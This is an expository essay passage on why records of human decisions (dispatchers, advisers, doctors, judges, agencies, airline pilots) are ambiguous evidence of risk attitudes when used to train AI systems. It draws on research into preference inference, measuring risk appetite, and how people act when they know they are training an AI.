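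A risk-neutral choice depends only on probability times harm, so we can't tell from any record of this choice whether the mistaken belief or the greater harm explains it. The mistake can also be very small, since believing the chance of an incident is 1.3% instead of 1% is enough to make the sure delay look better. Over 1,000 trips, a dispatcher would expect 10 incidents at the true rate and 13 at the mistaken one, a difference that luck alone often produces.

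Each explanation calls for a different response. If the dispatcher has the odds wrong, the system should use the right ones and take the second route. If an incident is really as harmful as 1,200 minutes of delay, the system should count it that way and take the sure delay. If the dispatcher dislikes risk, the designer has to decide whether to copy, adjust or override that attitude, and further calculation can't settle that choice. If the designer assumes the dispatcher has the odds wrong when the real reason is perishable cargo, the system will spoil one load in a hundred.

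Two further questions would separate the three dispatchers:

| Reason for taking the sure delay | Choice after learning the true odds | Choice between a certain incident and 1,000 minutes of ordinary delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk | Sure delay | Incident |
| Believes the chance is 1.5% | Second route | Incident |
| Counts an incident as 1,200 minutes | Sure delay | Ordinary delay |

The test works only if the dispatcher believes the stated odds and values an incident the same way whether it is certain or only possible. The dispatcher may also have several reasons at once. Someone who puts the chance at 1.1% and the harm at 900 minutes expects to lose 9.9 minutes on the second route, so even the slightest dislike of risk is enough to make them avoid that route. Correcting either number would reverse the choice, unless the dislike is strong.

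### Why more records are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. If $\pi$ is what the person does in every possible situation, then a planner and a reward function explain the behavior when

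$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only a person's behavior, $\pi$, and has to infer both the planner, $p$, and the reward function, $R$, behind it. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. Watching for longer doesn't help, since this holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

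When many explanations fit the same behavior, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that several absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person has no goals and just behaves this way. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they did, which makes every action a success. A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, because reversing both the person's goal and how well they pursue it takes little more than two minus signs. If the sensible explanation is that the dispatcher wants punctuality and chooses well, the opposite is that the dispatcher might want delay and reliably pick the worst way of getting it.

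If we assume nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever a system does, it will do badly by some goal that fits the records. Its result will fall short of the best possible one for that goal by at least half the largest shortfall any system could have.

An obvious objection is that nobody would believe in the incompetent lover of delay. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge one another's goals all the time and often reach the same verdict. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation. They call them normative assumptions and say a learning system needs some too. Everyday assumptions easily rule out the absurd explanations, but they are much less useful for the three dispatchers, who are all ordinary people.

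People lack shared assumptions about which choices under risk are mistakes. In a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. As Clatterbuck and colleagues explain, no consistent set of utilities for money fits both preferences. In both choices, taking the riskier option means exchanging an 11% chance of \$1 million for a 10% chance of \$5 million. The other 89% is the same under either option, so an orthodox theorist would call the pair of preferences a mistake, though others would call it a reasonable regard for certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their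 minds after hearing an argument for one side. A designer who wants a system to remove people's mistakes and keep their goals must decide whether this pattern is a mistake, and cannot settle that by observing people's choices.

The 2017 methods for estimating risk attitudes also make assumptions of this kind. For example, Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that rewards are known, and Singh and colleagues assume six features of cost. Even with those assumptions, the envelope did not show whether the driver who stayed six car lengths back misjudged the leader's braking or disliked the risk.

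Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, among other things, examining how a person reaches a choice. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want money, and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but she relies on different evidence in each case. For a dispatcher, the equivalent might be a log of what appeared on the screen before each decision. Someone who always opens the cargo list first is probably thinking about spoilage. This is still an interpretation, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the observer must be confident that the parts of a calculation mean what they appear to mean.

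### What the right assumptions can recover

If a designer does know the general form of a person's reasoning, a learner can separate the person's goals from their attitudes to risk reasonably well. Tung and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their robot could choose among seven movements in a crowd, such as slowing down or turning left. For each movement in each scene, they ran 50 simulations and recorded five features of each result, including the closest approach to a pedestrian, progress toward the goal and the number of collisions. The simulated users all had the same goals, with weights such as 0.30 on progress and −0.25 on collisions, and differed only in how they handled uncertainty. Some judged by the average, some used Tversky and Kahneman's published estimates, in which losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, and some used a stronger version in which losses weigh three times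 as much.

The score was regret, the difference in value between the movement the user would have chosen and the one the learner chose, in scenes the learner had not seen. With risk-sensitive users, the learner that assumed cumulative prospect theory had lower regret than the one that assumed users judge by the average, and the order reversed with users who did. Tung and colleagues suggest that a learner with the wrong theory distorts its estimate of the user's goals to fit cautious choices. Their results fit this explanation, but regret measures the quality of the chosen movements, so it is only indirect evidence about the inferred goals.

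The test also gave the more complex learner a large advantage, because the simulated users followed the theory that this learner assumed. No human subjects took part, and a real person may follow neither theory. The comparison shows that a wrong assumption about risk can make a learner perform much worse, but it does not show which assumption is right for people.

Regret of this kind also takes the user's own choice as the standard. In the strong version, a 1% chance receives a weight of about 12%. On that weight alone, the dispatcher's second route would look like a loss of 94 minutes. A person who believed the chance was 12% would make the same choice, and most designers would want to correct that belief. If the person knows the chance is 1% and still gives it a weight of 12%, it is less clear that there is anything to correct. A learner that minimizes regret reproduces the choice in both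 cases.

### Limits that look like attitudes

An operator may also take or avoid risks because of their circumstances. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that simply wants the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. It has a budget $b$ that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. Its expected total from step $t$ onward is then

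$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R)\big] + \sum_{b' > 0} \Pr(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b').$$

The maximum in the first term caps the agent's loss at what it has, which encourages risk because the agent ignores the part of a disaster that exceeds its budget. The sum encourages caution because it covers only the futures in which the agent still has budget left, so running out forfeits everything it could have earned later.

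Their example is an AI assistant whose user leaves when accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, which always earns 1 point. It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, an average gain of 7. Or it can give a very detailed answer, which has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 4.5. If only one answer remains and the user has 10 points of satisfaction left, the assistant can lose at most 10 points. The averages then become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gambles on the detailed answer. When many answers remain and satisfaction is low, it plays safe and asks for more detail. When satisfaction is high, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average.

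There is only one assistant, and its stated goal is risk neutral throughout, but an observer who didn't know about the budget might conclude that there were three, each with a different attitude to risk. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user would not stop the gamble, because the assistant already ignores everything beyond the first 10 points.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove their results for perfectly rational agents with a single resource and known odds, and they did not study human operators. But the same incentives are easy to find at work. Suppose a dispatcher's bonus shrinks with every minute of delay and is gone after 100 minutes. The dispatcher can lose at most 100 minutes' worth of bonus in an incident, so the expected loss is 1 minute's worth on the second route, against 10 for the sure delay. The dispatcher would take the second route even if the firm lost 8,000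 minutes to an incident. Now suppose the firm dismisses anyone who has an incident but tolerates 10-minute delays. A dispatcher with many years of wages ahead would take the sure delay every time, however relaxed they are about risk.

A system trained on either dispatcher's records would learn that dispatcher's reaction to the pay scheme or the dismissal policy. The system has no bonus or job to lose, so it would repeat the behavior without the reason for it. The dispatch log will rarely contain the information a designer needs to detect this, such as who pays for an incident, who gets the blame, and how close each operator was to a limit when they chose.

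### Asking people directly

If work records are ambiguous, a designer might measure risk attitudes separately, as economists often do with a list of lotteries. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose ten times between a safer lottery that pays \$2.00 or \$1.60 and a riskier one that pays \$3.85 or \$0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery on the fifth line, and a risk-averse person switches later. Between 56% and 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse, depending on the condition.

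The list removes much of the ambiguity in the dispatcher's case, because the experimenter states the odds and all the outcomes are small sums of money. But the answers are hard to apply to anything else. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such methods and recommend against using hypothetical choices to calibrate an AI system. Holt and Laury found that people avoided risk more when they would really receive the money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. A user who clicks through hypothetical gambles while setting up an assistant is therefore likely to look bolder than they are.

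Different methods of measuring risk appetite also give different results. People are much more averse to risk when they price a lottery to sell it than when they price one to buy it. Holt and Laury's later review found that people's ranking also changes from one method to another, so the most cautious person on one test may be in the middle on another. A designer therefore can't correct for the choice of method by subtracting the same amount from everyone's score.

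People's willingness to take risks also varies between parts of life. In a survey of 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, self-reported willingness to take risks in one area, such as driving or money, had a correlation of about 0.5 with willingness in another. Answers about money would therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in answers about driving. A single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation across all areas, so a general question about risk is useful, but predictions based on it could still be quite wrong for any one job.

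Dohmen's group asked people how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is the crudest measure, but the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall tendencies. Holt and Laury, by contrast, found little evidence that choices between lotteries explain the risks people report taking in life. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that a system start with the general question, put the user in one of five broad classes, and then refine the estimate by observing and questioning the user in a single field. For airport trips, the classes range from arriving six hours before an international flight to arriving one hour before.

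They recommend asking questions as well as observing, because a system that only watches may read too much into what it sees. It might infer that a trader rejected a safer stock when the trader never looked at it. But answers can also mislead, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Someone who has just missed a flight will probably call their plan too risky, even if it was a good bet.

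A designer thus has to choose between two imperfect kinds of evidence. Lotteries let researchers control the odds and stakes, but they bear little resemblance to the job. In records of the actual work, the odds, the stakes and the operator's personal exposure are all uncontrolled. The best test would add stated odds and real consequences to the work itself, but this is hard to arrange for jobs where the consequence is a crash.

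### People who know they are training a machine

Even a careful record of real work may be unrepresentative if operators know it will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether such knowledge changes people's choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. They analyzed 213 participants, who each responded to 24 proposals for splitting \$10. About half knew that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this every round. This group rejected more offers of \$1 to \$3 than the others did, although rejecting them cost money. The groups did not differ on offers of \$4 to \$6.

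In five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people rejected more unfair offers when they knew their answers would train an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. An operator who once helped to train a system might therefore behave differently afterwards, so a designer who collects new data from that operator may not get a cleaner sample.

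It is uncertain why people reject unfair offers when training AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Wouter Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the setting may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Three later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support this. Participants still rejected unfair offers when training the AI to accept them would have earned them more, both immediately and later. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found a narrower effect in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, where participants became more generous only when the algorithm might later harm them too.

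The effect may also be rarer outside the laboratory, where decisions aren't each marked with a webcam icon. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their answers train an AI, and most chose not to read how this would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. A company that collects records under an ordinary consent form may therefore mix two kinds of data, and it won't be able to tell them apart unless it also records who read the form.

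These experiments all concern fairness, and none measured risk. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' remark that people in their driving game changed their style between sessions to "do better". Nobody in this literature has tested whether drivers leave a longer gap once they know a car will learn from it, or whether traders become bolder to make the system look clever, though both are easy to imagine.

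If drivers did become more careful, a designer shouldn't necessarily treat the change as an error. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal through their actions from the ones they state, and note that people may want an AI system to do better than they do. A driver who leaves a longer gap because the car is learning from them may be showing how they want it to drive. The record would then be a better measure of the risk they want the car to take than of the risk they normally accept. A designer has to know which of these the system is supposed to learn before deciding whether to tell people that it is recording them.

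## Differences between people and institutions doing the same work

Researchers measure how much operators differ by looking for settings where similar cases reach different people. If patients see whichever emergency doctor is free, each doctor should treat about the same mix of illness over several hundred visits. A lasting difference in their hospital admission rates then comes from the doctors. It may reflect their attitudes to risk, but also their skill, information or incentives, and some studies separate these better than others.

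### Financial advisers

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used records from four Canadian financial firms with more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. They measured the share of each client's portfolio held in equities. Advisers responded to clients' stated risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients held 40% in equities on average, and the most tolerant held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and other client characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in equity share. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the two combined explained 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the equity share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most tolerant clients.

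Clients choose their advisers, so a bold adviser may attract clients who are already bold. Foerster and colleagues checked this with clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held. In the working-paper version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) also ran an analysis limited to the new investments such clients made with each adviser, since old investments can be costly to sell. Lasting differences between clients explained 31% of the variation in how risky these investments were, and accounting for the adviser as well raised the figure to 47%. The test covered only 471 advisers, and a client who loses an adviser may have some say in choosing the next one. Even so, matching between like-minded clients and advisers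 is unlikely to account for most of the difference between advisers.

Advisers' own portfolios partly predict how much their clients hold in equities. More than half of the advisers invested through their own firm, which let the researchers compare their holdings with their clients'. For every 10 percentage points of extra equities in an adviser's own portfolio, clients held about 2.5 points more, after allowing for the clients' characteristics. Advisers aged 60 or older also put about 10 points more of their clients' money in equities than the youngest advisers did, although older advisers held no more equities themselves. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this is because equity funds pay higher commissions and advisers close to retirement worry less about their reputation.

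An adviser may hold a lot of equities because they like risk or because they expect high returns. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that most advisers invest their own money much as they advise their clients to. They trade often, buy expensive funds, chase past returns and diversify too little. Someone who recommended those funds only for the commission would have little reason to buy them, so mistaken beliefs are the more likely cause. Haliassos (2024) reports that advisers recommend more risky assets when they are more tolerant of risk or more optimistic about returns over ten years. A system trained on advisers' recommendations would learn their forecasts along with their attitudes to risk, and less about the clients than the clients might expect.

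### Emergency doctors

*Triage decisions for emergency department patients with chest pain* (Pearson, Goldman and Orav, 1995) comes closest to testing whether a professional's own attitude to risk changes what happens to other people. The emergency doctors at one teaching hospital took a six-question test of risk taking. Over a year, doctors with high scores admitted 31% of their chest-pain patients, those with medium scores 44%, and those with low scores 53%. After adjustment for clinical factors, a patient's odds of admission were about half as high with a high-scoring doctor as with a medium-scoring one, and nearly twice as high with a low-scoring doctor. A second questionnaire, which measured how stressful the doctors found uncertainty, did not predict admissions.

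The risk-seeking doctors sent 92 patients home. Four to six weeks later, 91 were alive and the researchers could not trace the other. The risk-avoiding doctors sent 66 home, of whom 64 were alive, one could not be traced, and one had died of heart disease during a later hospital stay. These results do not suggest that the risk-seeking doctors were careless, but the groups are far too small to rule out a difference in a rare event such as death.

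*Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) analyzed 2.1 million visits to 2,098 doctors in 105 emergency departments for US veterans between 2011 and 2019. It compared doctors within the same department, adjusting for the hour and date of the visit, the room, the patient's age and sex, and how urgent the case looked on arrival. Doctors' admission rates were unrelated to their patients' earlier illnesses, which suggests that doctors who admitted more patients and those who admitted fewer were seeing similar people.

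Doctors at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% of patients with chest pain, and doctors at the 90th admitted 56.6%. The doctor's identity explained 9.3% of the variation in these admissions, more than the patient's age (5.8%) or the urgency rating (4.4%). Some of the spread must be luck, since a rate based on 100 visits, the minimum in the study, can easily be off by 5 percentage points. But doctors who admitted more patients with chest pain also tended to admit more with shortness of breath (a correlation of 0.73), which luck would not explain.

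The extra admissions did not reduce deaths within a week or a year. Over the following month, chest-pain patients of the doctors at the 90th percentile averaged 1.96 days in the hospital, compared with 1.54 days for patients of those at the 10th. Coussens and Ly did not measure other possible benefits of admission, such as reassurance or less severe illness.

It is tempting to call the doctors who admit more people risk averse, but a less skilled doctor can produce the same record. Suppose two doctors both admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 2%, which means that they count a missed heart attack as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Among 100 patients, 40 have a 5% chance and 60 have a 0.5% chance. A doctor who can tell the groups apart admits 40 people. A doctor who can't tell them apart sees 100 patients who each have the average chance,

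$$\frac{40 \times 5\% + 60 \times 0.5\%}{100} = 2.3\%,$$

and admits them all. The two have identical attitudes. A system that copied the second doctor would fill the hospital because of poor diagnosis, and lowering its aversion to risk would be the wrong repair. With a threshold of 3%, it would send everyone home.

Coussens and Ly think their results are consistent with differences in skill, because the doctors who admitted fewer patients also ordered fewer tests and had no more patient deaths. They add that doctors may also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty, how much risk they accept before admitting a patient, or how easily they can arrange follow-up care, and that their data can't distinguish among these explanations. Fear of being sued may also explain some of the variation. Relias Media's *Malpractice fears may make ED docs defensive* describes a study of 33 emergency doctors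 and 1,134 patients in which the doctors most afraid of lawsuits were more likely to admit patients and order tests, even when the patients were at low risk.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, found that doctors also differ greatly in how often they scan comparable patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Doctors who scan more find clots in a smaller share of their scans, as one would expect if they include patients who are less likely to have a clot. Their reason for scanning these patients could again be fear, habit or a different estimate of the danger.

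### Judges

Bail decisions let researchers separate leniency from accuracy more cleanly, because the judge has a narrow task and the court later records whether released defendants came back. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting whether they will return to court. Within a given courtroom and shift, which judge hears a case is close to random. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 758,000 of these decisions. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same data to test whether any preference at all could explain a judge's decisions.

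Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, of whom 40% fail to appear, and detains another group, of whom at most 20% would have failed to appear. A judge who accepts a 40% risk should also accept a 20% risk, so no single way of weighing a missed hearing against needless detention explains both decisions. Information the judge picked up in the courtroom doesn't explain them either, because a judge who used it well would still release people who were, on average, more likely to appear than those detained. We can't observe how many detained defendants would have missed a hearing, so Rambachan and Ludwig set an upper limit using similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

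The test was applied to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 between 2008 and 2013. At least five of them (20%) made decisions that no preference allowed by the test could explain. These judges treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. The other judges may also have made mistakes, since the test only detects mistakes when no allowed preference could explain the decisions.

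The result still depends on an assumption about what judges may care about. Rambachan and Ludwig allow for a judge being more lenient toward, for example, younger defendants or those with less serious charges, but they don't let the judge's preferences depend on every recorded detail. Without such a limit, a complex enough set of preferences could explain any decisions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general. The figures describe an older system, since New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

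Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, removed differences in leniency in another way. They compared each judge with an algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge could not score better by locking up more people. The judges, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, see the algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Ninety percent of them did worse than the algorithm, because more of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again, and the remaining 10% did better. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random choices.

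The skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so a designer can't find the judges worth copying by picking the strictest or the most lenient. Many of the less skilled judges' errors would also be easy to mistake for caution. These judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

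### What agencies spend to save a life

Institutions differ too, sometimes by much larger factors than people do. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over \$10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was \$19,000 for medical measures, \$48,000 for preventing injuries and \$2.8 million for controlling toxins, about 150 times the medical figure.

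These figures measure what protection costs in each field, which is only a rough guide to what anyone has decided to pay. A hospital may have cheap ways to save lives that a chemicals regulator lacks, which could explain part of the gap. Cost-benefit rules show an agency's own standard more clearly. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life", which adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay \$142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay \$14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this \$14.2 million value for analyses with a base year of 2025.

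Agencies have not always put the same dollar value on preventing a death. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that in 2009 the transportation department used \$6.0 million, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used nearly \$7.9 million. A rule that cost \$7 million for each death it was expected to prevent would have passed the EPA's test but failed the transportation department's. Agencies' figures can also be close. The transportation department's figure for 2024 was \$13.7 million, and Kearsley (2025), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, gives \$13.6 million as the health department's central estimate.

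An agency can also change its practice abruptly. The Independent's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (2026) reported that the EPA had valued a statistical life at around \$11.7 million but had stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that limits on fine particles and ozone prevent. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* quotes the agency's stated reason, that it lacked confidence in the modeling. A benefit without a dollar value counts as zero in a comparison of dollar costs and benefits, even though the agency did not declare those lives worthless. A system trained on the agency's decisions from before the change would judge a new air-quality rule very differently from a system trained on later ones.

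None of this variation is a difference in risk attitude in the strict sense. An agency that multiplies expected deaths by a fixed price is risk neutral about deaths, whatever the price is. An agency with a higher price will pay more to reduce the same risk, so it would look more cautious in its records, like the dispatcher with perishable cargo.

### Pooling many operators or copying one

Companies often train a system on all their operators' records together, which seems fairer than picking one operator, but the result may resemble none of them if they differ consistently. In Singh and colleagues' driving game, one participant followed the leading car at about six car lengths and another at about three. A model that averaged the two would follow at four and a half, which neither participant chose.

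For yes-or-no decisions, the result depends on how the system turns its predictions into actions. Suppose one doctor admits patients whose risk is above 2% and another admits those above 6%, so only the first admits a patient at 4%. If the first supplied 300 records of patients at 4% and the second supplied 100, a model trained on all of them predicts admission for such patients with a probability of 75%. A system that takes the most likely action admits all of these patients, copying the doctor who supplied more records. A system that acts at random in proportion to its predictions admits about three-quarters of them and sends the rest home, so it treats equally ill patients differently, which neither doctor did.

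Pooling can also distort inferences about operators' attitudes. When a designer fits a single model to several people, the model can account for their different responses to the same situation only by treating those responses as partly random. The designer may then mistake disagreement among the operators for carelessness.

Pooling also gives more weight to operators who handle more cases or clients. In Rambachan and Ludwig's main sample, the 25 busiest of the 265 judges heard 43% of the cases. Among the Canadian advisers, the median had 24 clients and the top tenth had more than 200 each. A system trained on every client's portfolio would mostly learn from advisers with many clients, whether or not they gave the best advice. A designer could weight the operators equally instead, but would then rely more on the less busy ones, about whom there is much less evidence.

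There is still a good argument for pooling. If people's differences are mostly noise, averaging removes some of it. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the information on file. The less skilled judges did worse than the algorithm's predictions of their own decisions, apparently because they added noise when they departed from their usual pattern. The skilled judges did better than the predictions, which suggests they used relevant information that wasn't in the file. Imitating judges from the file alone would therefore improve on most of the judges in that city but lose the best judges' advantage.

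Averaging many people's decisions does not remove the errors or incentives they share. If most advisers chase past returns and buy expensive funds, adding a thousand more of them to the training data only reinforces those habits in the system. If every doctor in the data orders extra tests for fear of lawsuits, the system will order extra tests too.

Training on one operator avoids blurring different people's risk appetites together, and one person's choices are more likely to be consistent. But the system also inherits that person's quirks. A system trained on an adviser at the 75th percentile of risk-taking would put about 20 percentage points more of its clients' portfolios into equities than one trained on an adviser at the 25th, for reasons that have little to do with the clients. A human adviser's quirks affect a few dozen people, who can consult another adviser. A system that copied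 that adviser could give the same tilt to hundreds of thousands of portfolios, which would all lose value together in a market crash.

Data from one institution reflects its circumstances as well as its staff's willingness to take risks. A hospital's admission records depend on its doctors' judgments, its supply of beds, its lawyers' advice and how soon a local clinic can see a patient. A system that learned to admit patients freely where follow-up care was scarce would keep doing so if it were moved to a city where patients could see a specialist the next morning.

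Designers can keep more of the information by recording who made each decision and training the system to predict each operator separately. The system would report that one doctor would admit the patient at 4% risk and the other would not. That describes the doctors more accurately than a 75% chance of admission, but the hospital still has to choose which doctor the system should follow.

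## Accepted risk compared with policies and legal limits

A hospital that doesn't want to choose between its doctors could have the system follow its written admission policy instead. In many jobs, a policy or law specifies how much risk to take. But skilled people often break these rules, usually without harm, so a designer has to decide whether the system should follow the rule or the practice. The behavior of airline pilots is unusually well documented, because most airlines analyze the data their aircraft record in flight.

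### Landings that pilots should have aborted

A landing approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with its flaps and landing gear set, suitable engine thrust and a moderate rate of descent. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, published guidelines in 2000 that required pilots to meet all these criteria by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, and by 500 feet in clear weather. An approach that fails any of the criteria below that height is unstable. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

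Crews rarely abort unstable approaches. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4% of approaches are unstable, and that about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, about 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches are unstable, and crews abort about 120 of them and land from the other 3,880 or so.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around* (2022) also found, in American data from 2015 to 2018, that 3% of unstable approaches led to a go-around. The figure was 16% for approaches it classed as egregious. Crews therefore went around more often when the danger was greater, but they still landed from about five in six of the worst approaches. Compliance also varied widely between airlines. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (August 2026) warns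 that crews are continuing more unstable approaches to landing than before.

These percentages depend on how analysts define instability. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) describes a European program that checks 12 criteria. It counts an approach as unstable if the aircraft fails at least three of them between 1,000 and 500 feet, or at least one below 500 feet. A pilot who descends slightly too fast at 700 feet may have broken the airline's rule without appearing in this count.

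Many airlines make a similar allowance when they monitor their own pilots. Blajev and Curtis (2017) note in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the full report behind the Foundation's figures, that many monitoring programs report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although the policy requires a go-around for breaking even one. So the managers who wrote the rule also accept more risk than it allows. Of 128 managers surveyed, only 32% said they knew how often pilots across the industry comply with go-around policy, and those who gave an estimate put the rate at 20% on average.

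### How much danger the pilots accept

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents. They reason that 65% happen during approach and landing, and that a go-around would have prevented 83% of those. The estimate is shaky, because elsewhere they apply the 83% only to runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Applying it only to excursions, which make up about a third of all accidents, would lower the estimate to about 27%. Also, about half of landing excursions followed a stable approach that went wrong only at the end.

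AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports a more direct figure from the British regulator. In the regulator's data from 2024 and 2025, continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely.

That is a good reason to avoid unstable approaches, but it doesn't settle what a pilot already in one should do. The pilot must either land or go around, and going around is also dangerous. Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Pilots also get little practice, since a typical short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing would be riskier, but they don't calculate when that is.

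### What pilots thought of their decisions

The Foundation commissioned an online survey to find out why crews continue unstable approaches, and 2,340 pilots from around the world completed it in 2012. Each pilot described either the most recent unstable approach they had continued or the most recent one that ended in a go-around. Just over half of the pilots had experienced both kinds in the past five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one or the other. The table gives this group's average answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the strongest agreement.

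| Pilot's view | Described a go-around | Described a continued approach |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| We should not have made that decision | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| We went around, or took the risk, needlessly | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| I agree with my company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |

The pilots who continued saw little risk at the time, but many later thought they had decided wrongly. They mostly described their landings as normal and reported little criticism from their companies.

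Pilots were randomly assigned to describe either a go-around or a continued approach, so the two groups were probably similar, but the events they described differed. Pilots reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the continued approaches, and water, ice or other contamination on the runway in 12% and 6%. The pilots who continued may therefore have seen less risk partly because there was less. Both groups also knew how the flight had ended when they answered, and those who had gone around had a reason to remember the danger as serious.

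In *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*, Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013) give more weight to the pilots' state of mind. They argue that good weather can lull a crew into thinking an unstable approach is manageable, and that breaking the rule becomes normal once everyone does it. Pilots who continued the approach also reported more pressure from colleagues to land and more worry about losing face.

Some of these landings may not reflect a decision. Only 46% of the randomly assigned pilots who described a continued approach said the crew had discussed going around. Blajev and Curtis conclude that in most such crews nobody decided to continue. A system trained on the flight data would still treat each landing as evidence that the pilot preferred landing to going around.

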